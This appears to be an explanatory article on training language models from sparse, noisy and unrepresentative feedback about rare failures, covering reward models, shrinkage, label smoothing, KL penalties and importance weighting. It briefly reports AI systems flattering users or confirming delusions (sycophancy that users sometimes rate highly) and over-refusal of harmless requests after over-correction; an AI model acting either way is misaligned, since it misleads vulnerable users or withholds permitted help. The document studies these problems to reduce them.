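# Training AI Models on Sparse, Noisy and Unrepresentative Feedback About Rare Behaviours

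## How feedback on rare cases reaches a model, and what goes wrong with it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. Developers then adjust the models' behaviour in a later stage called post-training, which relies heavily on feedback. People or other models judge the responses, and training makes the kinds of response they rate highly more likely. This method works best when there are many judgements. For a request that few users ever send, or a mistake that appears once in many thousands of answers, a developer may have only a handful of judgements or none. Some of those judgements may be mistaken, and most may come from people unlike the average user. The subject here is how to collect feedback on such cases, how much weight to give each piece, and how strongly to change the model in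 response.

A failure that is rare as a share of conversations can still happen many times a day. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They found that 0.076% had a severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning that the exchange could lead the user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming a story of persecution. They calculated that, at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

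### From judgements to training

Most training feedback consists of comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer stores the responses and the choice as a preference pair. Other feedback comes from ratings of single responses, such as a score from 1 to 5, or from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the better response in a comparison may still not be a good one. Raters often record how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. A pair in which one response endangers the user then counts as much as a pair in which one response is slightly wordy.

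Nobody can pay people to judge every response a model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the human judgements and gives any response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give for a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$:

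$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

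This step handles rare cases badly in two ways. Each pair adds one term of equal weight to the total, so a kind of prompt that supplies one pair in a million accounts for a millionth of the weight. The formula also makes no adjustment for small samples. Suppose four raters compare the same two responses and split three to one. The best-fitting gap between their scores is then $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. If only one rater compares them, there is no best-fitting gap, because the fit keeps improving as the gap widens. The formula therefore treats a single judgement as stronger evidence than four that disagree. In practice, the gap is limited by the reward model's use of the same parameters for all prompts and by any regularisation the developer adds.

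Thumbs and similar reactions need a slightly different reward model because they come without a second response to compare against. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained one to predict whether a chatbot message would receive a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages did, and the team raised their share to 10% of the training examples. Even ordinary production systems require a decision about how much weight to give a rare signal.

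Reinforcement learning is the step that changes the model itself, called the policy in this setting, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour.

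Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a starting model. Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' response probabilities. The exact solution, which Chi and colleagues also give, multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, a response that scores two points below its alternatives falls to about a seventh of its former probability. An answer that the model used to give once in 100,000 times would still appear about once in 740,000 times. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs. This method, called direct preference optimization, is based on the same two formulas.

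According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback remains central to post-training, but current post-training often also includes synthetic data that models generate from written specifications of good behaviour. Labels can also come from a judge model, a language model that grades responses in place of a person.

### Rare prompts and rare outputs

A deployed model's overall failure rate is the sum, over all prompts, of each prompt's share of traffic times the probability that the model fails on it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this probability the elicitation probability. A failure can be rare because the prompts that cause it are rare or because the model seldom fails on them.

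Users rarely write that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about one in 10,000 messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A model may still fail often on such prompts. In OpenAI's automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, an earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 27% of them, and its successor in 92%. OpenAI picked those conversations because they tend to draw out bad responses, so the 27% does not describe everyday traffic.

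A rare output, by contrast, is a response the model seldom gives, even to a common prompt. An example is an obscenity in answer to an everyday question. To measure how rare such outputs are, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, took 20 short English prompts from real chats and had a small open model (Qwen3.5-0.8B) answer each of them 50 million times. They then searched the answers for seven unwanted traits, such as a profane word or a Chinese character. The cases they kept had probabilities from about 1 in 10 down to about 1 in 100,000. At the low end, 50 million answers to one prompt contained about 500 instances. The answers were at most 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and a text search was enough to spot the trait. The study therefore gives an idea of how much work it takes to find rare outputs, but it is little evidence of how often large commercial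 models misbehave.

The two kinds can have the same overall failure rate but need different data. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from a person in a delusional crisis, and the model handles one in ten of those badly. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000. A developer who gathers 1,000 such messages, or has clinicians write them, will see about 100 failures, which is enough to learn from. The hard part is obtaining the messages and finding raters competent to judge the answers.

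Now suppose the same overall failure rate comes from answers to everyday questions. Another 1,000 everyday questions, answered once each, will produce no failures 99 times out of 100, and if raters compare random pairs of answers, about one pair in 50,000 will contain a failure. Here the developer has plenty of prompts but lacks bad responses. The developer can produce bad responses on purpose, for example by instructing the model to misbehave, but none of the methods Xun and colleagues tried was both quick and realistic. The quick ones gave instances quite unlike those the model produces unprompted. Fine-tuning on genuine instances came closer, but required first sampling the model enough times to find them.

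### Sparse, noisy and unrepresentative

Feedback is sparse when there are few judgements per case. Users seldom rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. They gave about 200 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings over some 36,000 turns of conversation, covering 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. In the public trial reported in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users of an earlier research chatbot liked or disliked 6 to 7% of turns, but those using the smaller of its two versions marked only 0.04% of turns as rude or inappropriate.

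Feedback is noisy when a second look or a second rater would produce a different judgement. When paid crowdworkers reviewed the ratings in the *BlenderBot 3* trial, they disagreed with 30% of the users' likes and 21% of their dislikes. Even the psychiatrists and psychologists who graded ChatGPT's answers in mental-health conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of them. Some of this disagreement is error, which repeated rating can reduce. If each rater is independently right three times in four, a majority of nine is right about 95% of the time, though a rare case seldom gets nine raters. Some is also real difference of professional opinion, which extra raters can measure more exactly but not resolve.

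Making feedback less sparse can also make it noisier. Nam and colleagues proposed inferring users' satisfaction from the tone of their next message. This gave a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the feedback buttons did. But in a check of 150 turns, the automatic label matched the human one only 75% of the time.

Feedback is unrepresentative when the raters are unlike the people who use the model, or when the rated cases are unlike the rest. Lambert notes that professional workforces label most of the preference data for the best-known models, and these workers are not a cross-section of users. Selection bias is also likely in thumbs ratings, because users choose whether to rate and which conversations to rate. Heart reactions at Meta clustered in a few uses, including personal writing and emotional bonding with the chatbot. More data of the same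 kind would fix sparseness and average out much of the noise, but the feedback would still be unrepresentative. In Claude's feedback data, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same users would probably make a developer more confident in the mistaken conclusion that these conversations were better than average.

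### Ten million conversations

In a hypothetical case, a model fails in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the developer has 10 million conversations on record, including 100 failures. If users rate 1% of conversations and are as likely to rate a failure as any other conversation, the developer can expect one rated failure. The chance of having none is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If users rate 2% of conversations, as in the Google study, the expected number rises to two and the chance of none falls to 13%. At the 1% rate, the developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of at least one rated failure.

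Mistaken ratings can hide the one real complaint that does arrive. The 10 million conversations yield 100,000 ratings, so if users give a mistaken thumbs-down to just 1% of the conversations they rate, the real complaint sits among 1,000 false ones. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Differences in who chooses to rate can shift the figures either way. If people who encounter the failure are five times less likely to rate, perhaps because they do not notice it, the chance of having no rated failure rises to 82%.

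False complaints are the easiest of these problems to deal with, since a small team can reread 1,000 conversations. But rereading the complaints does not find the other 99 failures, because nobody rated them.

### Two errors, four views

A developer who has that single complaint can under-correct or over-correct. Under-correction leaves a real failure in place because the evidence for it was too thin to act on, was outweighed by more numerous judgements, or never reached the developer. Over-correction changes the model more, or more widely, than the failure warrants. Any change is too much if the complaint was a misclick, and even a change made in response to a valid complaint may affect similar but harmless cases, as when a model starts refusing innocent requests that resemble a dangerous one (over-refusal). Acting strongly on every lone complaint reduces under-correction but increases over-correction.

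Researchers and developers have four broad answers. The first is to change the model less than the raw feedback calls for, and to pull an estimate based on few judgements towards the average of similar cases, which statisticians call shrinkage. The second does the opposite and gives each rare failure an importance weight, so that it counts for more in training than its frequency would allow, on the ground that it otherwise has too little effect. The third is to repair the sample first; its supporters hold that neither adjustment means much until the developer knows who gave the feedback and which cases never received any. The fourth is to stop relying on case-by-case feedback for rare behaviours, and instead write rules for how the model should behave and have judge models apply them to as many cases as needed.

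These approaches can be combined, but they depend on different assumptions about four factual questions. The first is whether training ever encounters the rare failure, because importance weighting can only amplify feedback that exists. The second is what happens when companies train models on their users' feedback. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mislead in a consistent direction, collecting more of them or weighting them better will not help, and the case for written rules grows stronger. The third is how far a correction from a few examples spreads. Damping the correction makes most sense if it spreads widely and unpredictably, but if it barely reaches beyond its own examples, developers need a stronger correction or more data. The fourth is whether anyone can tell that a rare failure remains. Without some way to check, a developer who damped a correction too much would see the same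 clean test results as one who damped it just enough.

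## The case for damping corrections drawn from little data

When a failure is rare, even an accurate judge model can produce more false flags than real ones. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is bad and a judge model grades 100,000 responses. It flags all 100 bad ones, but it also flags 1% of the 99,900 good ones, or 999 responses. Only 100 of the 1,099 flags, about 9%, are real. A developer who trains on all the flags as if they were correct makes about ten good responses less likely for every bad one. If the judge's mistakes are random, they are spread across unrelated responses and their effects partly cancel. But if the judge tends to flag one kind of good answer, such as blunt ones or ones that discuss drug doses, the effects add up and the trained model starts to avoid such answers.

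Rarity does most of the damage. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, an overview of how companies test changes to their products, give the general formula. If a share $p$ of cases is real, and the test detects a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of flags that are false} \approx \frac{(1-p)\,a}{(1-p)\,a + p\,s}$$

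In one example, 30% of product changes have a real effect, and the test detects 85% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. About 12% of its flags are false. If the same test were applied to something that occurs once in 1,000 cases, 98% of its flags would be false.

Rechecking flags with a second grader helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first grader's. A second grader of the same accuracy would clear all but about ten of the 999 flagged good responses, and 91% of the remaining flags would be real. The gain is smaller if the two graders make the same mistakes, as two judge models may well do. A flag that nobody rechecks is probably wrong, so the developer should damp its effect on training instead of treating it as correct.

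### How far to pull an estimate back

Honest ratings can mislead when there are few of them. Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018) retell the classic example, from baseball, in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*. The statisticians Efron and Morris estimated batters' skill from a small number of attempts. Their predictions improved when they pulled each batter's record towards the average of all batters, because a very good or very bad start is usually partly luck.

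The same reasoning gives an exact weight for feedback. Let $\theta_j$ be the true failure rate on one kind of prompt. Across similar kinds of prompt, the true rates vary around an average $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$. The observed rate $\hat\theta_j$ is right on average but has sampling variance $V_j$, which is large when there are few ratings. A shrunken estimate mixes the two:

$$\tilde\theta_j = \omega_j\,\hat\theta_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\mu$$

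This estimate can go wrong because of sampling noise, of which it keeps a share $\omega_j$, or because the kind of prompt really does differ from the average, and the estimate ignores a share $1-\omega_j$ of that difference. The expected squared error is therefore

$$\omega_j^2 V_j + (1-\omega_j)^2 \tau^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\omega_j$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

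The best weight on the raw rate is the between-group variance, $\tau^2$, divided by the sum of $\tau^2$ and the sampling variance, $V_j$. If the two variances are equal, the estimate moves halfway from the raw rate to the average. At the best weight, the expected error is $\tau^2 V_j/(\tau^2+V_j)$, which is smaller than the error from using the raw rate alone ($V_j$) or the average alone ($\tau^2$).

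Developers do not know $\tau^2$ in advance, but they can estimate it by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the observed rates. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of these methods in economics, illustrate this with schools in North Carolina. Estimates of how much each elementary school grade raised test scores had a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052. Squaring these figures suggests that noise made up a little under a fifth of the variance, so a typical elementary estimate should keep about 80% of its distance from the average. Middle schools had more pupils per estimate and less noise, so their estimates should keep about 95%.

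For thumbs ratings the weight takes a simpler form. If one rating has variance $\sigma^2$, then $n$ ratings have sampling variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the weight becomes $n/(n+k)$, where $k = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. The number $k$ says how many ratings the knowledge of similar cases is worth. Suppose it is worth 20 ratings, and on similar prompts 95% of responses are good. A new kind of prompt then gets four ratings, three of them thumbs-down. If each thumbs-down correctly reports a failure, the estimated failure rate is

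$$\frac{4}{24}\times 75\% + \frac{20}{24}\times 5\% \approx 17\%$$

The complaints more than triple the estimate, from 5% to 17%, but do not move it to 75%. How far they move it depends on how many ratings there are and on how much the similar cases are worth:

| Ratings, 75% of them thumbs-down | Similar cases worth 4 ratings | Worth 20 ratings | Worth 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 17% | 8% |
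| 40 | 69% | 52% | 25% |
| 400 | 74% | 72% | 61% |

With 400 ratings, the choice of $k$ makes only a modest difference. With four, it matters more than anything the users reported.

Shrinkage matters most when a developer searches for the worst cases. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% on each of 10,000 kinds of prompt, and each kind receives four ratings. About five kinds will get at least three thumbs-down by luck alone. These will top any list sorted by observed failure rate, and a developer who trains hard on them will be targeting prompts on which the model fails no more often than on the others.

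However, the average and the spread must come from a fair record. Schultzberg and Frånberg warn that a company cannot calibrate its shrinkage if it kept only its successful experiments or pooled dissimilar ones, no matter how many it has. A developer who estimates the average failure rate from complaints alone makes a similar mistake, except that complaints overrepresent failures rather than successes.

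Shrinkage also fixes a problem with the Bradley-Terry formula, which has no best-fitting score gap when the only rater picks one response. Ragain and colleagues point out that the raw fit has a unique solution only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, and no such chain starts from a response that lost its only comparison. Their shrunken scores predicted new comparisons better than the raw fit did, in online surveys and in several sports. The amount of shrinkage depended on which items had been compared as well as on the number of comparisons. A season of American football provides much more evidence about how two teams compare if they are in the same conference than if they are in different ones. Feedback on a rare topic may likewise be enough to rank the answers to one prompt well but provide little evidence of how they compare with answers to other prompts.

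### A test on 1,394 raters

In *PEBS*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Raj (2026) applied the shrinkage weight to the people who give feedback. The main data came from PRISM, a public collection in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Some people rarely go below 60 on such a scale, while others use the whole range. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences ignores these habits.

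Raj kept the reward model fixed and fitted a straight line from its scores to the ratings. One version used the same line for everybody. Another fitted a separate line for each of the 1,394 people with at least six ratings. The third shrank each person's slope and offset towards the population average, using the weight derived above. The root mean squared error on ratings left out of the fitting was 25.52 points with the shared line, 23.73 with separate lines and 23.33 with shrinkage.

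Shrinkage therefore did best, but separate lines had already supplied most of the 8.6% improvement. The benefit of shrinkage was clearer when Raj cut the number of ratings per person. Separate lines needed 20 ratings to match the shared line, while shrinkage did better than the shared line from five. With about three ratings, though, shrinkage did worse. In theory, shrinkage with the best weight cannot do worse on average, so the practical procedure departed from the theory where data were scarcest. Raj advises using the shared line until a person has given five ratings, but a rare failure may never receive that many.

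The method also does not change the order of responses. An upward-sloping line gives a higher predicted rating to whichever response the reward model already scored higher, so the corrected and uncorrected scores picked the preferred response equally often, in 68.34% of pairs. Shrinkage changed the size of the gaps between responses, which affects the strength of a training update, but it corrected no wrong choices. In a separate experiment, Raj used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on them. This raised accuracy on people absent from the training data by 9 percentage points in one model and 13 in another, though the 9-point gain comes from a single training run.

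The procedure failed badly on some base models. In this test, Raj used a different dataset and treated five qualities of a response, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With scores from a model trained to judge coherence, shrinkage cut the error by 42% on Phi-3-medium-14B but increased it by 171% on Llama-3-8B and by 110% on Yi-1.5-34B. The predicted scores of the two failing models were bunched closely together, which left little signal for fitting a slope, but Raj does not claim to have shown that this caused the failures. A developer would need to check the method on held-out ratings before relying on it.

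Raj also tested whether a person's background could replace their rating history. Of six characteristics (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English), only gender was reliably linked to how people used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in their offsets. These characteristics are thus a poor substitute for a few of a rater's past ratings. The finding concerns how generously people score, and does not show that different groups agree about what counts as a harmful answer.

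None of these experiments applied shrinkage to estimates of a rare behaviour's failure rate. The closest was a replication using 100 people's ratings of how harmful 150 prompts were, where shrinkage reduced the error by 9.7%. Applying this result to rare failures assumes that kinds of prompt vary around an average much as raters do. The mathematics is the same for any kind of group, and hierarchical models that correct user ratings apply it at several levels at once, but the gain depends on the data.

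### Smoothed labels

Shrinkage adjusts an estimate before training uses it. Developers can also put the brake inside the training itself, and one way is to assume that some labels are wrong. In direct preference optimization (DPO), training widens the margin $m$ between the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected one $y^-$:

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

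Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The ordinary loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, keeps falling as the margin grows, so a single label pushes the policy further without limit. Label smoothing, as *DARC* (2026) writes it, mixes in the opposite label with a small weight $e$, the assumed error rate:

$$L = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$, which reaches zero when $\sigma(m) = 1-e$. The best margin is then

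$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

An error rate of 10% caps the margin at 2.2, the same margin a developer would get by asking many raters about the same pair and finding that nine in ten agreed. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the more general result that if a share $q$ of the labels favours a response, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(q/(1-q))$. A single label makes $q$ equal to 1, and smoothing replaces that 1 with a more believable value.

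Choosing $e$ is harder than using it because estimates of annotation noise vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%, which would mean a cap between 2.9 and 1.4. *ROPO* (2024), a method for training on noisy preferences, cites studies that found 20% to 40%, and 40% would lower the cap to 0.4. Noise may be near the upper end of these estimates for rare cases, since even the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's mental-health answers often disagreed.

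The cap is also looser than it looks, and hardly limits training when $\beta$ is small, because the margin includes the factor $\beta$. Dividing the cap by $\beta$ gives the largest possible change in the log-odds between the two responses. At an error rate of 10% and $\beta = 1$, training can multiply the odds by at most 9. At $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

Smoothing has a mixed record in experiments. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, trained a small model, GPT-2-large, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels reversed. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 on average and smoothing scored 0.83, compared with 0.99 for training on clean labels. Smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87 when they instead applied it to the labels for a separate reward model and then trained the policy with reinforcement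 learning. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, tested smoothing without adding errors to the data, on three models with up to 7 billion parameters and seven sets of prompts. It did worse than ordinary DPO in 18 of the 21 comparisons.

These losses suggest that a uniform brake wastes good labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a different correction, which subtracts the opposite label instead of adding it:

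$$L = \frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) - e\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y^-, y^+)}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over many labels, this loss equals the one that clean labels would have given, and in the film-review test it reached 0.99. But it gives each label more weight than ordinary DPO does. At the start of training with $e = 0.1$, that weight is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for ordinary DPO and 0.4 for smoothing. With thousands of labels about the same behaviour, the extra weight offsets the updates from wrong labels. With only one label, no others can offset a mistake, and the loss falls without limit as the margin grows, so a single mistaken complaint does more damage than under the ordinary loss.

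Even with the right loss, a model needs more data to learn from noisy labels. By one calculation, reaching the same quality takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many training pairs, where $e$ is the error rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%. For a rare failure, those extra pairs often do not exist, which is an argument for making a smaller correction. However, accounting for uncertainty can sometimes make a correction larger. EBPO, a reinforcement-learning method that Raj compares with PEBS, applies shrinkage to the baseline for judging answers, which can increase the penalty on a failed answer.

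More selective methods try to damp only the doubtful labels. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, say that many robust methods are too conservative, and penalise the model's confidence only where the preference signal is weak. Cho and colleagues object to assuming the same error rate for every pair. Their method compares each label with the policy's current preference to set how far the label is treated as correct, reversed or a tie. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way with 30% of the labels reversed won 62% of comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels.

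That approach is especially risky for rare failures. If most preference pairs reward agreeable answers and a single pair correctly rewards contradicting a deluded user, the partly trained policy will probably favour the agreeable answer in that pair too. The method may then treat the one useful label as a mistake and train the policy in the wrong direction. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the signal becomes unreliable when the policy and the starting model share a systematic error, but they did not test this situation.

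### The KL penalty

The KL penalty, the most common form of damping, takes no account of labels. Under its exact solution, given earlier, the odds between two responses change by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between their scores. A gap of two points changes the odds about sevenfold at $\beta = 1$, 55-fold at $\beta = 0.5$ and less than threefold at $\beta = 2$.

The penalty has a serious limitation as a remedy for thin evidence. The shrinkage weight falls when there are few ratings, but $\beta$ stays the same whether a score gap rests on one judgement or a thousand. The penalty also gives rare prompts no special protection. The reward and the penalty are both weighted by how often a prompt occurs, so the frequency cancels out in the exact solution.

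The penalty is much smaller for removing a rare response than for making it common. Removing a response that has a probability of 1 in 100,000 adds about 0.00001 nats to the KL divergence, so the penalty has almost no effect. Raising the same response to a probability of one half adds about 5 nats. If the right reply to a person in crisis is one the starting model almost never gives, only a large reward will outweigh the penalty for making that reply common. A developer who increases $\beta$ out of caution may then leave the failure in place.

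The KL penalty is most useful against side effects. Because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, an update meant for a rare request can also change its answers to everyday ones. The penalty is calculated mostly on everyday prompts, so these changes incur a large penalty. This gives a developer real protection against four complaints altering thousands of unrelated answers, provided that training includes those everyday prompts.

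### Outliers and the decision to act

The main objection to shrinkage is that it improves estimates on average but makes some of them worse. In Raj's data, it helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%, and Raj recommends a separate audit of minority raters wherever rare extremes matter. Hull and Kolesár state that shrinkage understates true outliers. A severe rare failure is such an outlier. In the worked example, if the model fails on 75% of the new prompts, the estimate will average only 17% after four ratings and will take about 36 ratings to reach 50%. At the 1% rating rate used earlier, collecting 36 ratings takes about 3,600 conversations, of which about 2,700 go wrong.

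The simple formula assumes that a group's true value is unrelated to how much data it has. Hull and Kolesár note that this assumption fails if, for example, better schools attract more pupils. Models have probably had less training on rare prompts, which also get the fewest ratings, so there is reason to expect worse behaviour on them than average. Pulling the estimates for rare prompts towards the average of all prompts would then make the model look safer on them than it is. It would be better to pull those estimates towards the average of other rare prompts, if the developer has measured enough of them.

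The right amount of damping also depends on how failure rates are distributed across kinds of prompt. Suppose the model fails 3.5% of the time on 98% of prompt kinds and 80% of the time on the other 2%. The average is again 5%. After three thumbs-down in four ratings, Bayes' rule gives a 98% chance that a new kind belongs to the bad group, and the estimated failure rate is 79%, higher than the raw figure. The weight $\omega$ gives the best straight-line mixture of the raw rate and the average, but such a mixture works poorly when the two groups are this distinct. Hull and Kolesár found that more flexible methods improved little on the simple one for the schools they studied, but schools seldom divide into a large group that does well and a small one that does very badly, as model behaviour may.

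Supporters of damping can accept much of this and still reply that an estimate is not a decision. Schultzberg and Frånberg describe rules that put separate costs on acting needlessly and on missing a real effect. Let $P$ be the probability that there is a real problem. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a needless fix:

$$P \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1-P)\times C_{\text{fix}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{C_{\text{fix}}}{C_{\text{fix}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

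If missing a real problem is four times as bad as making a needless fix, the developer should act when the chance of a real problem is above 20%. In the earlier example, similar cases were worth 20 ratings. If their variation follows a beta distribution (the standard choice for rates) and any failure rate above 10% counts as a real problem, the chance of a real problem is 14% before the new ratings, and the developer should leave the model alone. After three thumbs-down in four ratings, the chance is 81% and the developer should act, even though the estimated failure rate has risen only to 17%.

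The same rule applies to the judge model's flags. A single unchecked flag has a 9% chance of being real, so the developer should not act on it if a miss is four times as bad as a needless fix. Acting becomes worthwhile only if a miss is about ten times as bad. Once an independent second grader has confirmed the flag, the chance is 91%, and the developer should act in either case.

This reply is more convincing for some actions than for others. In the worked example, one thumbs-down with no other ratings raises the chance of a real problem to 39%, well above the threshold, and some thumbs-down are misclicks. Acting every time makes sense if it means having someone read the conversation or write 50 similar prompts to test, since a needless check takes little effort. Retraining the model on one complaint is harder to justify, because a needless change may harm other answers, and the extent of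 that harm is hard to know. Schultzberg and Frånberg also penalise each further observation, which leads to a rule of acting when the evidence is strong, dropping the matter when it is weak, and collecting more when it is in between.

The severity of the harm moves the threshold for checking further than the estimate could plausibly move. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless check, as it might be when a user's life is at risk, the threshold falls to 1%. The estimate in the example started at 14%, so the developer should have tested those prompts before any user complained.

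## The case for giving rare failures extra weight

Developers can consider the severity of a harm in training, as well as when deciding whether to test a prompt, by making each example of a serious failure count for more than an ordinary example. Supporters point out that ordinary training improves average quality, and an average can rise while a rare failure gets worse. Suppose an update makes the answers to 99.99% of prompts better by 0.01 points and the answers to the other 0.01% worse by 50 points. The average still rises by about 0.005 points. If those few prompts come from people in a delusional crisis, the update has done serious harm even though the developer's main measure of progress has improved slightly.

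Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), a post on AI safety, makes an early version of the argument. Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody would accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He judges a learning system separately on the probability that it causes a catastrophe and on the reward it earns if it does not. A single average would give rare catastrophes almost no weight. Rewards in his model run from 0 to 1, so a failure in one of every 100,000 episodes can lower the average by at most 0.00001, which a trivial gain in everyday helpfulness would offset.

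Christiano himself proposes searching for catastrophes before deployment, using an adversary that looks for situations in which the system fails. Each failure enters the training data with a reward of −1, lower than any ordinary episode can receive. He assumes that a judge can recognise a catastrophe and that some policy avoids all of them. One commenter called the second assumption strong, because if the judge looks only at outcomes, some environments could produce the bad outcome whatever the system did. *Online Learning 2*, a later post, sets out formal conditions for learning to avoid catastrophes and describes those conditions as very tricky to meet. Giving extra weight to failures already on record is much easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will avoid catastrophes.

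### Importance weights

An importance weight multiplies one example's contribution to the training loss. The method was originally a correction for samples drawn from the wrong population, and Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the standard formula. If the examples come from a distribution $p$ and the developer cares about results under another distribution $q$, each example $x$ gets the weight $q(x)/p(x)$:

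$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\text{loss}(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_q[\text{loss}(x)]$$

A kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the training data but should make up 10% gets a weight of 10, and everything else gets about 0.91.

For rare failures, the developer has to choose $q$. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) describes one common choice, which gives every group the same total weight. With 990 ordinary examples and 10 rare ones, each rare example then counts 99 times as much as an ordinary one. A developer could also set the weights by harm. If a mistake on a rare prompt does 99 times as much damage as one on an ordinary prompt, the same weights make the training loss proportional to the damage.

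### Weighting the worst group

Fixed weights of this kind correct for how often a group occurs, but some groups are also harder to learn than others. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, let the weights follow the losses instead. Their main method trains the policy to minimise the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. Because this can make average performance worse, they also describe a mixture:

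$$L = (1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

Here $L_g$ is the DPO loss on group $g$, $\mu_g$ is a fixed weight such as the group's share of the data, and $\chi$ sets how much the worst group matters.

Suppose ordinary prompts supply 99% of the preference pairs and have a loss of 0.2, while a rare kind of prompt supplies 1% and has a loss of 1.5. The average loss is 0.213, and the rare prompts account for only 7% of it. Halving their loss would lower the average by no more than a 4% improvement on ordinary prompts would. With $\chi = 0.5$, the weight of the rare group becomes

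$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 100\% = 50.5\%$$

Halving the rare group's loss now lowers the whole objective by 44%. The group's weight would be almost the same if it made up only one in 100,000 pairs, because the worst group gets at least half the weight no matter how small it is. Each of its pairs would then count about 50,000 times as much as before.

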